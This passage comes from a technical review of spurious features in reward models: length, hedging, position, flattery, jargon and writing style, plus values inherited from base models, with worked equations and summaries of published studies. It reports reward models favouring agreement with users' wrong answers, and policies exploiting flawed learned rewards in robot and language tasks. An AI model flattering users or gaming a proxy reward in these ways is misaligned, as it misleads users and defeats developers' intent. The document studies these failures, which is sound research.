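Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights θ†, which are zero for every spurious feature. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and let d be the difference between their features. The annotator chooses the first response with probability σ(β θ†·d), in which case Δφ = d, and otherwise Δφ = −d. Averaging over both outcomes gives

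μ = average of d × [2σ(β θ†·d) − 1] ≈ (β/2) Σθ†

by the same approximation as before. Substituting this into the equilibrium gives Σθ = Σθ†, and so θ = θ†. The model recovers the true weights, including the zeros. In the table, this is the row with a lead of 0.06.

The cancellation also holds without the approximation, because with enough data, logistic regression recovers the true weights whenever the labels follow a logistic model in the features it receives. The exception with zero volume is therefore the standard textbook case, and it fits the paper's own assumptions. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature would not change anyone's preference, and their objective averages over data generated from true weights with no spurious part. As they note, their formula requires only the statistics of the feature differences, not Bradley–Terry annotators, but whether those statistics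 cancel depends on how annotators choose.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a similar result for ordinary regression. In their example, a photograph shows a boat against a blue background. They keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object such as a truck, and measure how much the model's output still varies with the original label. If the labels depend only on the core feature, here the boat, plus random noise, and nothing penalizes large weights, this reliance on the background is zero on average, even when boats and blue backgrounds are strongly correlated.

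Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on the cancellation. They trained linear models by stochastic gradient descent on three kinds of data:

- The researchers set the averages and correlations of the feature differences directly, without simulating an annotator. The spurious weights approached the predicted values.
- Simulated annotators used both core and spurious features. The spurious weights matched the prediction after a correction for large score gaps.
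- Simulated annotators used only core features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights rose, then drifted down, and were still above the prediction after 15,000 steps.

The researchers attribute the last result to score gaps that grew too large for the approximation, but incomplete training could also explain it. If a core feature and a spurious feature have a correlation of 0.6 and true weights of 1 and 0, training under the linearized equations corrects the error in the sum of their weights four times as fast as the error in the difference. The spurious weight therefore rises to 0.24 as the core weight reaches 0.61, then starts to fall. With the paper's learning rate, 15,000 steps would leave it at about 0.08 if the features were on the same scale. So a model can rely on a spurious feature for much of its training, and stopping early preserves some of that reliance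 even if further training would remove it.

The cancellation also raises a question about how the plateau experiment generated its labels. In the paper's general description of the linear data, annotators respond to all the features, but the settings listed for the plateau experiment generate labels from the core features alone. If the labels depended only on core features, the spurious weights should have shrunk as the data grew, and accuracy on the flipped pairs should have risen well above chance. The experiment also capped the total size of the weights. A cap can leave some spurious weight, but with a correlation of 0.75 it would not by itself push accuracy below chance. The spurious features therefore probably carried information about the labels that the core features did not.

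In another demonstration in the appendix, of a linear reward model, the spurious feature is identical to one of the core features in every comparison. No amount of such data could separate the two, and gradient descent from zero would split the weight equally between them. The theorem requires Σ to be invertible, which it isn't when two features are identical, so the demonstration illustrates ambiguous data rather than the theorem.

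*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a forum post by three of the same authors, restates the result as a claim that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. The post assumes unlimited data, no perfect correlations, and error-free labels, meaning labels that never favor the worse response. Bradley–Terry labels are different, because a Bradley–Terry annotator sometimes chooses the worse response. But if the feature differences follow a normal distribution, error-free labels still make μ proportional to Σθ†, so the spurious weight is again zero. The claim about every correlated feature is therefore too strong, even under the post's assumptions.

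### What breaks the cancellation

Real preference data can differ from the textbook case in several ways, some of which produce a spurious weight that no amount of data removes.

The simplest reason a reward model gives weight to a correlated feature is that annotators respond to that feature themselves. If they give correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, the model will learn those weights, and more comparisons will only make its estimate of the 0.3 more precise. The labels are consistently wrong, so simplicity bias plays no part.

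A spurious feature can also track the labels themselves, including their errors. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyzes a setting in which labels depend on core features and spurious features depend on the labels. Suppose the label equals the core feature plus noise of variance a, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance b. The best prediction of the label is then

[b × (core feature) + a × (spurious feature)] / (a + b)

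The core feature gets the larger weight only if a is smaller than b. This agrees with the paper's theory, in which training reliably learns the core features only when they are less noisy than the spurious ones. The plateau experiment may have been of this kind.

Annotators' mistakes may also not take the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Flipping one label in five at random is harmless in the linearized equations because it multiplies μ, and therefore every weight, by 0.6, so weights that were zero stay zero. Problems can arise when annotators are no more certain about large differences in quality than about small ones. Suppose the better response leads by 1 point of correctness in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half, and annotators choose it 60% of the time in both. Suppose also that it is the longer response in 90% of pairs.

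A linear model has to predict a preference three times as strong for a lead of 3 as for a lead of 1, which doesn't fit these labels. Length helps correct the misfit because it indicates which response is better without indicating by how much. With β = 1, the best weights are about 0.12 per point of correctness and 0.13 for being longer. If the better response leads by only 1 point and is shorter, the model scores the worse response slightly higher. Annotators ignored length in this example, and unlimited data would not change the result.

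### A core feature that the model reads poorly

In all these calculations, the model receives the exact value of each core feature. A real network has to work out from the text whether an answer is correct, and it may do so badly. Simplicity matters here because a network will often extract a feature less accurately when doing so takes more computation.

Let the core feature c and the spurious feature s have unit variance and a correlation of 0.6, and let the labels depend only on c. The network reads s exactly, but instead of c it receives c plus independent noise of variance v. Solving the regression gives

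weight on the noisy reading = 0.64 / (0.64 + v)

weight on s = 0.6v / (0.64 + v)

| Noise variance v | Weight on the noisy reading of c | Weight on s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

When the reading of the harder feature is perfect, the spurious feature s gets no weight, even though the two are correlated. As the reading gets worse, weight shifts to s, which is easier to read. As the reading becomes useless, its weight falls to zero and the weight on s rises to 0.6.

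These weights are the best possible for the training distribution, so more comparisons of the same kind do not change them. The claim by Moya and colleagues therefore holds for models that measure core features imperfectly, even if annotators never respond to the spurious feature. Their neural-network experiment resembles this case because its core features were noisy measurements of a hidden quality score.

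The cost appears when the correlation changes. Let c and s now stand for the differences in correctness and length between two responses. If they are normally distributed and v is 1, the model scores the more correct response higher in the following share of pairs:

| Correlation between length and correctness in use | Weights learned in training | Length ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in training | 79% | 75% |
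| 0 | 70% | 75% |
| −0.6 | 61% | 75% |

Using length raises accuracy by about four percentage points on data similar to the training data, so a developer comparing the two models on held-out pairs would pick the one that uses length. That model becomes less accurate than the other once length stops predicting correctness.

In a real network, training can also improve how accurately the network reads correctness (c), but an easily read correlate such as length (s) reduces the benefit of that improvement. Without s, going from no information about c to a perfect reading would remove all of the network's squared error. When s is available, it already accounts for 36% of the variation in c, so a perfect reading would remove only the remaining 64%. Gradient starvation can reduce the benefit much further.

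### Penalties on large weights

A preference for small weights has a similar effect even when the model reads every feature perfectly. Bombari and Mondelli show that a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, makes a regression rely on the spurious feature. This happens because spreading a prediction over two correlated features takes smaller squared weights than putting it all on one. In the example with a correlation of 0.6 and true weights of 1 and 0, an effective penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.87 and 0.07, and a penalty of 1 changes them to 0.45 and 0.16.

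Tuning the penalty on the training distribution does not solve this. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on that distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. They also give an upper bound on this reliance that grows with the simplicity of the spurious feature. By their definition, a feature made up of many numbers, such as the pixels of a background, is simpler when more of its variation lies along a single direction.

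The effect can occur even when developers add no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli analyze networks with a random first layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. These networks behave like a linear regression with an effective penalty that depends on the number of parameters. Reward models differ from these networks in many ways, so the result is a reason to expect some shrinkage in reward models, but it does not indicate how much.

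### Separating the labels from the limits of the learner

In a linear model, the effects of annotators' habits and the network's poor reading of correctness add. Suppose annotators give length a weight of 0.3, and the network reads correctness with a noise variance of 1. The learned weight on length is then about 0.67, of which 0.30 comes from the labels and 0.37 from the poor reading. New labels from annotators who ignore length would reduce the weight to 0.37, while a base model that read correctness perfectly would reduce it to 0.30. We can't tell from the total weight alone which change would help more.

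A reward model can misjudge a response either because it lacks information or because training favors simple functions. If an annotator checked a claim against a source that is neither in the response nor in anything the base model learned, even an ideal learner with no simplicity bias would fall back on length. If the answer contains a sum that the network could have checked but did not learn to check, the amount of computation required is a plausible explanation. To separate the two causes, researchers could give the reward model the missing source, or train a larger model on the same comparisons, and see which lowers the weight on length.

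The noise in the example is also simpler than a real network's errors because it is independent of length. A real network may misjudge long answers more often than short ones, or treat a confident tone as evidence of correctness. The regression would then give different weights, and a spurious feature could influence the reward through the network's estimate of correctness. Checking only for a separate weight on length would miss this influence.

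## Which surface features trained reward models reward

Researchers measure a reward model's reliance on a surface feature either by correlating the feature with the score across ordinary responses or by editing the feature in a response and checking how the score changes. Edits usually give better evidence because surface features can correlate with real quality, but an edit rarely changes only one feature.

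### Robots, length and flattery

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so human preferences didn't affect them. The learned rewards ranked new pairs well but produced bad policies.

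| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the reward should depend on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. But the network learned to reward a low signed difference between their positions, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The two measures agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most training examples. The signed difference is also a simpler function, because its graph is a straight line and the graph of distance is V-shaped. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it. Researchers call this error causal confusion, or reward confusion in reward learning,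 as in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024).

The scratching task is a better test of simplicity. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the target, at a new spot, without pressing too hard. The network received all this information but did not learn to combine it, even with more data or a larger network. When the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch, performance improved greatly. This input made the core feature easier to read without changing the preferences, which came from a program instead of people. This is good evidence that a reward model can miss a feature because it is hard to compute, although these were small networks that started from random weights.

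Michaud and colleagues found a similar effect in two Atari games, also using true rewards as the training signal. In Seaquest, the on-screen score changes at the same moment as the reward, and the network relied mainly on the score. In Breakout, the score updates one step too late to help predict the reward, and the network relied on the ball's position.

For language models, length was the first feature to get close attention. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, WebGPT (questions labeled by people), Stack (technical questions ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies). They then trained policies on these rewards and compared responses of similar length from before and after this training. In this comparison, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27%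 on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, with a set target length. These policies beat the starting policy about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did (56% versus 58% of the time on WebGPT, and 64% versus 63% on RLCD). The language models that judged the answers may favor long ones, but they were not simply choosing the longer answer, because the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

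*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for sycophancy in human preference labels. It described each pair of responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. Other things being equal, people tended to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (about 72%). The two models may still have used different features, since noise in the labels limits the accuracy of both.

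### Five reward models and five biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of tests on recent reward models. Three of their five models come from the company Skywork and share a training pipeline but have different base models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters). The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and also uses Llama 3.1. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on DeBERTa.

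The table gives the main results. The length column shows how much accuracy changes when the correct answer is verbose instead of concise. The position column shows the standard deviation of accuracy as the position of the correct option changes in multiple-choice math questions.

| Reward model | Length: change in accuracy (points) | Hedging: drop in accuracy (points) | Position: variation (points) | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | Style: average correlation |
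|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 9.4 | 27.7 | 63% | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | 30.6 | 17.2 | 43% | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | 23.1 | 7.8 | 24% | 0.09 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −25.0 | 22.6 | 10.8 | 58% | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 31% | 0.11 |

**Length.** For each grade-school math problem, the researchers collected a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, about 180 words. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 480 words. A reward model should score the correct answer higher than the wrong one in either version. DeBERTa did so only 49.5% of the time when the lengths were similar, which is about chance, but 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was much longer. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was longer. The Ai2 model's accuracy, for example, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

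Developers trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rise with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Among 64 answers to the same math problem, the correlation is close to zero. The models may therefore penalize only padding, or unusually long answers to simple problems. People may dislike padding too, but that would not justify ranking a wrong answer above a padded correct one.

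**Hedging.** The researchers compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four question sets. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also usually preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer hedged, although the hedged version should score higher. On the math questions, the Skywork Llama model preferred the hedged wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The Ai2 model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, preferring hedged wrong answers 63% of the time.

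Another test attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favor high confidence on the questions it can answer. The correlation between favoring high confidence and being able to answer the question was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

To test for **position bias**, Fein and colleagues kept the response the same and changed the order of the options in the question. They report an effect of 2 to 28%, although the smallest variation in their detailed results is below one point. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. When the options were written out in a sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy differed by 24 points between the first and last positions on math questions but did not differ on another question set.

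To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions on which a model ranked the right answer first, then added a user's suggested answer. The models favored wrong suggestions in 24% to 63% of cases. The four newer models favored right suggestions 84% to more than 99% of the time, but DeBERTa did so only 60% of the time, although it had ranked the same answers first without the suggestion. Much of DeBERTa's apparent sycophancy may therefore come from unstable judgments. The Ai2 model shows sycophancy more clearly, because it almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it but gave it up 58% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one.

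**Writing style.** One measure of how closely a response matches a language model's style is how much probability that model assigns to it compared with other models. For ten language models and 4,800 chatbot responses, the correlations between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

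Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favor the styles that are common in their training data. This can't fully explain why all five reward models favor the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because one of them, DeBERTa, is older than Qwen2.5. Responses in that style may simply be better on average. The researchers did not edit the style of the responses, so the evidence for this bias is weaker than for the other four.

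### Lists, jargon and vague answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people judge the edited responses, which none of those tests did. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data.

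Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people also preferred lists, and the disagreement was only about 15%. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Language models used as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

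These percentages show the direction of a bias better than its size. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so if two responses differ only in jargon, even a tiny bonus for jargon makes the jargon version score higher every time. In a sample of the training data where only one response had jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that learned exactly this difference would still score the jargon version higher in all the edited pairs.

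Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. Part of the apparent amplification comes from comparing a model's consistent choices with noisy human votes. This does not explain why the people who judged the edited pairs usually disagreed with the models about jargon. Perhaps the responses with jargon in the training data were also better in other ways. A reward model that measures those other qualities poorly would then learn to reward jargon itself, as in the earlier example of a noisy measure of correctness.

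### Surface features in the benchmark

Benchmarks for comparing reward models also contain surface patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a system to find such patterns without a person naming them first. A language model reads samples of a dataset and proposes patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as "the response has more than 300 words". The system keeps the patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data and again in another.

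On RewardBench 2 the results differed by subset:

- In Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, the odds of being a rejected response were 6.4 times as high for responses over 300 words. Having more than three bullet points had a similar effect.
- In Ties, where a question has several equally good answers, responses much longer than the question had twice the odds of rejection.
- In Safety, apologetic language raised the odds of being the preferred response by a factor of 25.
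- In Math, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" raised those odds by a factor of 23.
- In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

A reward model that penalizes length would therefore gain points on Focus and Ties. If developers choose models partly by scores on benchmarks like this one, they may be selecting for the length penalty that Fein and colleagues found. Nobody has tested this, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not run reward models on the benchmark.

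A pattern that predicts the labels may not be spurious. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, so a reward model should favor refusals in those cases. A predictive pattern may also have no effect on a model. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, by editing patterns out of sentence pairs and measuring how much the predictions changed. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. The pattern most strongly associated with the labels, with an odds ratio of 10, had no reliable effect on either model.

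### Is a linear bias a simple one?

Fein and colleagues classify three of their five biases as low-complexity (length, hedging and position) and two as high-complexity (agreement and style). A bias is low-complexity if a single direction in the model's final hidden state captures it, so that developers can subtract that direction without doing much other damage. At first sight this supports the simplicity account, since the features that sound simplest are the ones captured by a single direction.

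This is weaker evidence of simplicity bias than it appears. Fein and colleagues say in their conference abstract that they categorize failures "by complexity", but the full paper describes the categories by whether a linear correction works on them. That is a narrower claim, since a feature that is linear in the final hidden state may take many layers to compute. They took their method for finding directions from a study of true and false statements, which also found linear structure, and truth is hardly a surface feature. Conversely, the parity of a string of bits has a very short description but is not linear.

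As a separate check, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state to detect each feature, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five reward models; an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| What the classifier had to distinguish | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose from concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
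| Hedged from direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the chosen option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

A linear classifier detects both style and position moderately well, and removing one direction takes away most of the signal for each. The comparison also favors the "simple" features, because the hedging examples all used the same phrase and the verbose answers were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, while the style examples came from ordinary chatbot responses. Subtle hedging in natural text might have looked complex too.

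The last row does not test whether agreement is linear. It tests whether the model's state distinguishes harmful agreement from helpful agreement, and the low values suggest that both kinds lie along the same direction. Agreement itself could be as linear as length. Suppose a reward model computes

score = a × (agrees with the user) + c × (is correct)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. When the user is right, the agreeing answer leads by a + c. When the user is wrong, it leads by a − c, so the model is sycophantic whenever a is larger than c. This is about as simple as a reward function can be, and it is linear in both features.

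The formula also suggests why subtracting the agreement direction tends to reduce both helpful and harmful agreement. On a question that the reward model would otherwise get wrong, a user's correct suggestion can help only through the agreement term. Some results fit the formula less neatly, including a case where the subtraction increased harmful agreement, so the two features probably overlap in the hidden state. Because overlap with useful information is different from complexity, Fein and colleagues' categories are a practical guide to which biases developers can subtract, but only weak evidence about which ones a simplicity bias produced.

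Another problem for a purely simplicity-based account is that it can explain why a reward model uses length at all, but not whether the model scores longer answers higher or lower. DeBERTa and the newer models differ in the direction of their length bias, most likely because their training data differ.

### Annotators, data or network?

A surface bias can come from what annotators like, from correlations in the data they labeled, or from the network. The evidence suggests that the source varies by feature.

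Annotators' tastes are a good explanation for why reward models favor lists. In the sampled training pairs where only one response used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time, and a separate group of people also preferred lists in the edited pairs. On lists, then, the reward models have mostly learned what people chose, which may or may not be what developers wanted.

Human preferences explain some of reward models' bias toward flattery, but perhaps less than researchers first thought. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model could learn from these cases to reward agreement in general, including with users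 who are wrong, even if annotators never favored that. This would be a shortcut in the strict sense. Alternatively, annotators may have missed some of the users' errors and preferred responses that agreed with them.

Position bias is the hardest of these biases to attribute to annotators. Fein and colleagues note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so the training comparisons probably contain little information about whether the first option should be preferred. Language models have well-documented position biases, and a reward model may inherit them from its base model.

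Experiments by Singhal and colleagues suggest that even a single preference, the one for longer responses, has more than one source. They rebalanced each dataset so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, then trained new reward models.

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
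| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the imbalance in the data caused the correlation between length and reward. The imbalance was slight, but the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length, since its accuracy fell nearly to chance without the imbalance. On RLCD, the correlation persisted without the imbalance, so a simple imbalance can't be the main cause there. Annotators' tastes can't be the cause either, because people did not choose between the RLCD responses. The remaining correlation could come from real differences in quality that go with length, or from the network.

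To separate the three sources properly, researchers would need to retrain the same base model on rebalanced comparisons, train different base models on the original comparisons, and have the original annotators judge the edited pairs.

None of these studies combines all three. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest, but the people who judged their edited pairs were not the original annotators, and they report the four reward models' results mainly as averages. Singhal and colleagues changed the data but did not ask people about edited responses. Fein and colleagues compared networks trained with the same pipeline but collected no human judgments.

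The two Qwen-based models allow a small comparison between base models, because they come from the same family and pipeline and differ mainly in size. The larger one has a smaller hedging penalty, less variation with position on the math questions, weaker correlations with style, and much less agreement with wrong users (24% against 43%), but a slightly larger length penalty. We would expect this overall pattern if reward models fall back on surface features when they can't judge correctness well. However, this is only one pair of models, and the larger one also had stronger pretraining, so the comparison can't show whether it judges correctness better or started with different biases.

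## What a reward model takes from its pretrained language model

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so a function can also be simple in the sense that learning it requires only a small change to that model. If training favors such functions, the pretrained model determines which rewards are easy to learn, and two reward models built on different pretrained models could learn different values from the same comparisons.

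### What counts as a small change

The idea has an exact form in one special case. Suppose training adjusts only the added linear layer of an explicit reward model and leaves the hidden states alone. If some setting of that layer ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss converges to the direction that solves

minimize ‖u‖² subject to u · (h_chosen − h_rejected) ≥ 1 for every pair

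Here u is the list of weights in the linear layer and h is the base model's hidden state for a response. Razin and colleagues use this known result in their analysis of reward models. The result means that training selects the reward with the smallest weights, given how the base model represents the responses.

In a made-up example, two reward models are trained with the same loss on the same comparisons, but one is built on base model A and the other on base model B. The chosen answer in every training pair is both correct and longer. In A, the hidden states of the two answers differ by 3 units along a length direction and by 1 unit along a correctness direction. The smallest weights that produce a score gap of 1 are 0.3 on length and 0.1 on correctness, so length accounts for 90% of the gap. In B, the two distances are swapped, and correctness accounts for 90%. On a new pair where the correct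 answer is shorter, the reward model built on A scores the wrong answer 0.8 points higher, while the one built on B scores the correct answer 0.8 points higher.

In practice, training usually changes the rest of the network too. One could measure the size of that change by how far the weights move, how many bits it takes to describe the new function given the old one, or how much the model's answers change. These measures can rank the same changes differently. A slight adjustment to an early layer may alter the answers to every kind of question, while a change that affects only medical questions may require larger adjustments.

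### Agency words and communion words

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that reward models inherit values. It compares ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

Their approach builds on exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete response to a prompt. Because the vocabulary is finite, the search finds the best and worst one-token responses exactly, without sampling. In an earlier study, members of the group used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, favored variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models,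 the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

Christian and colleagues measured such differences systematically using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The lists include agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). The researchers scored nouns from these lists as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

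When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which would not happen if the models simply gave certain words high scores regardless of the prompt. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium-sized difference.

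Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favored communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the preference was stronger in Gemma-based models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second word list, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For "best" prompts, Llama-based models favored words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But only the care result clearly reversed for "worst" prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, each family favored the same words for both kinds of prompt, so those results may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

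### The same difference in the base models

Christian and colleagues then calculated the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed the same split between agency and communion, so the difference exists before any preference training.

The researchers also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward, as DPO does with a policy and its reference model. The reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 grows with the log of the ratio between a token's probability under model 2 and its probability under model 1. This log ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that both models would almost never produce. Suppose one token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, and another's rises from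 10% to 60%. The log ratio is 6.9 for the first token and 1.8 for the second. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, which gives about 0.000003 for the first token and 0.63 for the second. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to favor ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

They applied it to the "greatest thing ever" prompt with Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2. Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Larger models therefore did not converge on the single ranking that a strong version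 of the natural abstractions theory might suggest. They could still share the concepts of love and freedom but weigh them differently.

### Training on identical comparisons

The ten public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models. To separate the two, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models in agency and communion rankings was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. Both models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's score for "families" rose and its score for "accuracy"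 fell.

An explicit reward model can't inherit this difference directly from word probabilities, because developers remove the layer that computes them. The new linear layer initially encodes no preference between "freedom" and "love". A plausible explanation is that the comparisons teach it a general direction for good answers, and that "freedom" lies further along this direction in Llama's hidden states than in Gemma's. Christian and colleagues did not test this, and they note that learning how values pass from one model to the other will require studying the networks' internals.

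They also varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but larger datasets reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, with about 40,000 samples, would fall well short of that.

There were two exceptions:

- **Qwen.** A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others did not shrink during training and may have grown, and it persisted after more than 100,000 comparisons.
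- **Regularized models.** Public reward models from another group still had a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had kept the base model's word-prediction layer and added a loss term that preserves its ability to generate text.

The regularized models fit the idea of simplicity relative to a base model, since the added term discourages large changes to the hidden states. But they are weak evidence for it because they also differed from the other models in data and training.

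The Qwen-based model fits less well with the idea that reward models simply keep part of their starting point, because more comparisons should then have brought it closer to the others. Perhaps training on the same comparisons has a different effect when the hidden states are organized differently, as in the made-up example of models A and B.

An absolute measure of simplicity can't explain these results, because "love" is not a simpler answer than "freedom". But explaining them doesn't require any preference for simplicity. Chatbot comparisons probably contain little information about what the greatest thing in the world is, so any learner that starts from an existing function and changes it only as needed to fit the data would keep its old answer. The experiments show that the starting point matters and that data can partly override it. To show that the size of the required change also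 matters, researchers would have to teach the same base model several new values and test whether it learns those that need smaller changes from fewer comparisons.

This inheritance also affects how developers can control a policy. The KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's values in the policy. Christian and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty would solve only half the problem, because the reward model has inherited values too.

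### Hidden states or particular words

Two reward models with the same base model can also learn different things from the same comparisons if they compute the score differently. Razin and colleagues showed this by comparing explicit reward models, which compute the score from the hidden state, with implicit ones, which compute it from the probabilities of the words in the response.

They worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. For an explicit model with fixed hidden states, the change is

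change in score = η × g × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. The words matter only through the hidden state, so a paraphrase gains about as much as the original if the base model represents them similarly.

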